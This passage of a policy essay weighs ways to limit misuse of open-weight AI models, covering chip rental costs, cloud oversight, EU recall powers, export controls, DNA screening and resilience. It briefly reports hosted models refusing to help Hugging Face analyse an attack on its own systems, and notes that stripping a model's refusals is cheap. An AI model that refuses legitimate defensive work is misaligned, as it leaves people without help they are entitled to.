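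Renting chips is also cheaper than the size of the model suggests. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 35 chips cost about $2,500 a day. A novice who has less than $1,000 and needs months of help could not afford that, but a small group with $50,000 could rent them for almost three weeks.

The barrier also falls over time. Storing each weight in half a byte would cut the number of chips Kimi K3 needs to about 18, with some loss of quality. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, can cut the number much further. Hadley points out that a small specialised model routinely beats a large general one in a narrow field. Businesses value distillation for that reason, and a motivated attacker may need only one narrow skill. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers keep finding more efficient algorithms, which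 let capable models run on a wider range of devices.

Epoch AI found that models that can run on a consumer GPU match the best models from at most a year earlier, which gives a rough idea of how long the size barrier lasts. The finding concerns general ability, and small models may lag further behind in virology or hacking. Still, a regulator who relies on a model's size to limit misuse should plan for only a year or two of protection.

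### What cloud companies can see

As long as a model needs expensive hardware, most people have to rent that hardware, and the rental company can refuse them. How much the company knows depends on what it sells. An inference provider runs the model and sells the answers, so every request passes through its servers. A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but usually not which model they are running.

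The inference provider can therefore do much of what the developer of a hosted model does. It can filter requests, and its customers cannot switch the filter off as they could on their own machines. Hadley wants providers to check customers who run stripped models at scale. The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise argues that the debate focuses too much on chips and too little on the places where people use AI, such as cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools.

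Competition between hosts makes this hard to enforce. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* welcomes this because it pushes prices towards the cost of computing. But a customer refused by one company can also try another. A developer keeps a little influence through its licence. According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Kimi K3's licence obliges large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could in principle make customer checks a condition of that agreement, though small or lawless hosts would escape it.

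A cloud company that sees only machines and payments will find it very hard to pick out a dangerous customer, because a group that rents eight chips for a weekend looks like any of thousands of small businesses. Identity checks would still help investigators after an attack and might deter some people from attempting one. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs. The rule never took effect, and it would not have covered an American planning an attack at home.

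### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the most direct legal power over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

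Recall comes from product safety, where a manufacturer can trace the buyers of a faulty car and repair it. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider can recall a hosted model in an afternoon. With an open-weight model, it can delete its own download pages, ask other sites to delete theirs and tell known business customers to stop using it. But it has no list of the other people who hold copies, and it cannot disable those copies.

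Anonymous re-uploads are also difficult to deal with, because Article 93 applies to providers. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission would then have to rely on the original developer, which doesn't control the new page, or on the platform that hosts it. Gorwa and Veale found in 2024 that neither the EU's rules for online platforms nor its rules for AI clearly covered such platforms.

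Timing limits the power further. Before the Commission acts on a suspected systemic risk, it evaluates the model, and it may also open a dialogue with the provider. If that takes two months, people will have copied a popular model many thousands of times. The power is most valuable before the weights are out, while the developer is still hosting the model. The prospect of a fine may also make a developer test more carefully, at least if it does enough business in Europe for the fine to matter.

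### What American export controls can reach

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, or what foreigners may receive within it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still reduce the risk, but "only at the right chokepoints". Published weights are not one of them. The most ambitious American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule exempted weights a developer had made public, so a company could avoid the control by publishing the model's weights. The forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* is named after this result.

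The exclusion makes some sense, because a ban on exporting a file that is already on servers around the world would be almost impossible to enforce. But it leaves the government with no export control over the models it cannot recall. In any case, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

Hosted models are easier to stop in practice, but the legal basis for doing so is uncertain. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 treated access by foreigners as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether this fits the department's own rules. Those rules have traditionally covered transfers of the technology itself, such as source code, and have classed cloud computing as a service outside their scope.

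Chips are physical objects, so controls on them are more practical. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. Since January 2026, an exporter seeking case-by-case approval for chips bound for China must certify, among other things, that customer checks and safeguards on remote access are in place (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

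These rules may slow the training of the next powerful open-weight model, but they do very little about one that is already out, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a small group anywhere can get hold of eight chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive models.

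Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering going further, with an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This could remove the most convenient copies, which would help against casual users. But she doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful, and observes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchases, including an instruction to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that nobody knows whether American courts would treat weights as protected speech. By November the administration was discussing a much milder measure, which would require companies to disclose that they use Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Disclosure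 would probably embarrass a company such as an airline, but it would not deter someone planning an attack, who has no customers to answer to.

An article in Just Security raises the most basic objection to export controls on open models: they do little about misuse at home, since the motivated minority in any country includes its own citizens.

### Controls at the source, and on the holder

China may have more influence over future open-weight models than the US or the EU, because its companies publish many of the strongest. In October 2026 its government proposed adding advanced AI to its list of technologies that require export permission. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft covers the weights and source code of models trained on sensitive data if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten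 on measures such as performance. Kimi K3 is large enough to meet the parameter threshold. A government spokesperson cited the danger that malicious groups might use such models to attack critical infrastructure.

A licence requirement of this kind applies at the only point when a government can still keep the weights from spreading. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and promises quick or automatic licences for open-source exports, so it may change little. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have had to register covered exports since 16 October, while officials collect comments. It also reports that it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model.

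Another approach is to punish people for having the file. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison. Unlike a recall, the offence applies to copies that people have already downloaded. A possession offence suits these tools because they have no legitimate use. A general-purpose model that is good at virology has millions of innocent users, so banning possession of it would be harsh and unenforceable. A narrower offence covering versions retrained for biological weapons might work better. It would hardly deter someone willing to die in an attack, but it would let the police arrest that person before the attack.

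### Checks that work whoever holds the model

Somebody who wants to start an epidemic needs biological material as well as advice. Many companies make DNA to order, and the careful ones compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. This screening works the same way whether the customer got help from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, a hosted model or a textbook.

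Suppose an outside check stops half of all attempts at the severe harm in the two-group example, and stops the more dangerous people as often as the less dangerous ones.

| Measure | Attempts that remain | Chance of a severe event in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00% |
| Takedown, 95 of 100 motivated users keep access | 95% | 0.95% |
| Takedown, 40 of 100 keep access | 40% | 0.40% |
| Outside check that stops half of attempts | 50% | 0.50% |
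| Check, plus takedown with 95 keeping access | 47.5% | 0.47% |
| Check, plus takedown with 40 keeping access | 20% | 0.20% |

The check cuts the risk by about 50%, ten times as much as the takedown with 95% retention. It keeps that advantage when the next model comes out, whereas people who lose one model may simply switch to another. It also stops half of the attempts by people who use no AI at all. If such a check costs $100 million a year and the event would cost $1 trillion, the check breaks even at a yearly risk of 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. That figure can include risk from all sources, whereas the break-even figure for a takedown can include only the risk that the one model adds.

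The assumption that the check stops dangerous and less dangerous people equally often is optimistic. Suppose ten of the hundred users account for half of the risk, and all ten know how to get round the check. It still stops 50 people, but they are all among the other 90, so the risk falls by 28% rather than 50%.

In practice, the screening of DNA orders has gaps. In an exercise made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 sent them. Screening was voluntary in most countries. The US government issued a framework in 2024, but it applied only to buyers with federal research funding, and an executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines and make DNA themselves, without a supplier to check the order.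 Screening also does nothing about germs that people collect from nature or steal, and neither Aum Shinrikyo nor the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters needed to order DNA.

Legally requiring every DNA synthesis company and every maker of benchtop synthesizers to screen for dangerous sequences, with regular test orders to check compliance, would close much of this gap. Regulating perhaps a few hundred companies is far more manageable than regulating everyone with a copy of a model.

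### Patches, early warning and vaccines

Defenders can reduce the harm from cyberattacks by fixing the security holes that attackers use. Once a hospital has installed the fix for a hole, an attack through that hole fails, however good the attacker's model is. Cyberattacks have no equivalent of a DNA order that a supplier could screen, because the attacker needs only a computer.

Installing a fix is often the slow step. Microsoft published a fix for one Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry worm spread through that flaw to computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. AI can help to find flaws and write fixes, but somebody still has to test a fix on an old hospital scanner, for example, and switch the scanner off to install it. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, so publishing fixes faster without installing them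 faster could help attackers for a while.

Defenders can reduce the harm from an epidemic even after an attack has started one. If infections double every three days, noticing the outbreak two weeks sooner means facing about 1/25 as many cases. Sequencing genetic material in wastewater is one way to notice an unfamiliar virus before many patients reach a doctor. Good masks and better ventilation work against germs that nobody has identified yet, so they are particularly useful against an engineered one.

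Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain gave the first authorised dose eleven months later. That was unusually fast, and it built on years of research into related viruses. Vaccinating half the world's population took more than another year. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, wants to cut the first stage to 100 days, but no one has yet done so for a new disease.

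Rules meant to limit access can hinder such work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules written to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. Similarly, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its own systems.

### Limiting access or building resilience

Several researchers would put most of the effort into defences of this kind. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University argues that a dangerous AI skill is expensive and rare at first, then becomes cheap and widespread. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should monitor what the leading models can do and use the buffer to prepare, because preventing the spread permanently would require ever more intrusive controls.

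*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts preparations by when they take effect. Some make a harmful use less likely, some stop it from causing harm, and others limit the damage afterwards. For an engineered virus, these might be, respectively, banning possession of certain tools, screening DNA orders, and providing vaccines. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on access, which they expect to become less feasible as more developers can build advanced models.

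In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since a phishing email may look just like an ordinary business message. The email system that receives the message has more context, so they argue that the main defences belong there. They also think that trying to keep AI in a few hands makes society fragile, because its protection then depends on a few companies and fails as soon as one capable model gets out. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues for a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely.

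This argument is convincing for phishing and much of cybersecurity, where defenders see many attacks and can improve after each one. It is less convincing for an epidemic, where defenders may get no practice and, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a germ spreads faster than a cure. The best objection is therefore that resilience may come too late for the harms that matter most. Supporters of resilience can answer that limits on access have to hold in every country and at every company, year after year, because a single published model ends them.

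Much of the disagreement is about time. AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber skills, and models that run on ordinary computers may catch up about a year later. If those figures are roughly right, Toner's buffer lasts between several months and perhaps two years, depending on how much hardware an attacker can afford. Two months was too short for many hospitals to install one fix, and larger changes take far longer. Sharma describes the American programme to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks, which is still unfinished after six years. Congress first appropriated $1.9 billion for it, and approved costs later reached $4.98 billion. Replacing vulnerable controls in water and power systems may well be just as slow.

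To see what delay and defence each contribute, suppose a closed model first reaches a dangerous skill today and an open-weight model matches it in six months. From then on, the chance of a severe event is 1% a year. A defence that halves the risk takes three years to build.

| Policy | Chance of a severe event within ten years |
|---|---|
| No extra delay, no defence | 9.1% |
| Open weights delayed by another six months | 8.6% |
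| Defence ready after three years | 5.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |
| Open weights delayed until the defence is ready | 3.4% |

Delaying release by another six months achieves little by itself, because it postpones the risk once, while the defence halves it every year. But withholding the weights until the defence is ready removes two-fifths of the risk that the defence alone would leave. Every capable developer would have to agree to wait three years, which is hard to imagine with the present gap of a few months. If governments do nothing during those years, the delay only postpones the risk.

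Few people in this dispute reject the other side's tools altogether. Transformer's contributors want technical safeguards and new standards as well as a better prepared society. Another Just Security article doubts that export controls can contain AI but accepts that they may gain time. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post on dri.es, argues for blocking a release only if rules about products and their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. By that test, the case for holding back a model with dangerous biological capabilities is fairly strong today, because DNA screening is patchy and a vaccine takes most of a year. That case would weaken as screening became compulsory and vaccines came faster.
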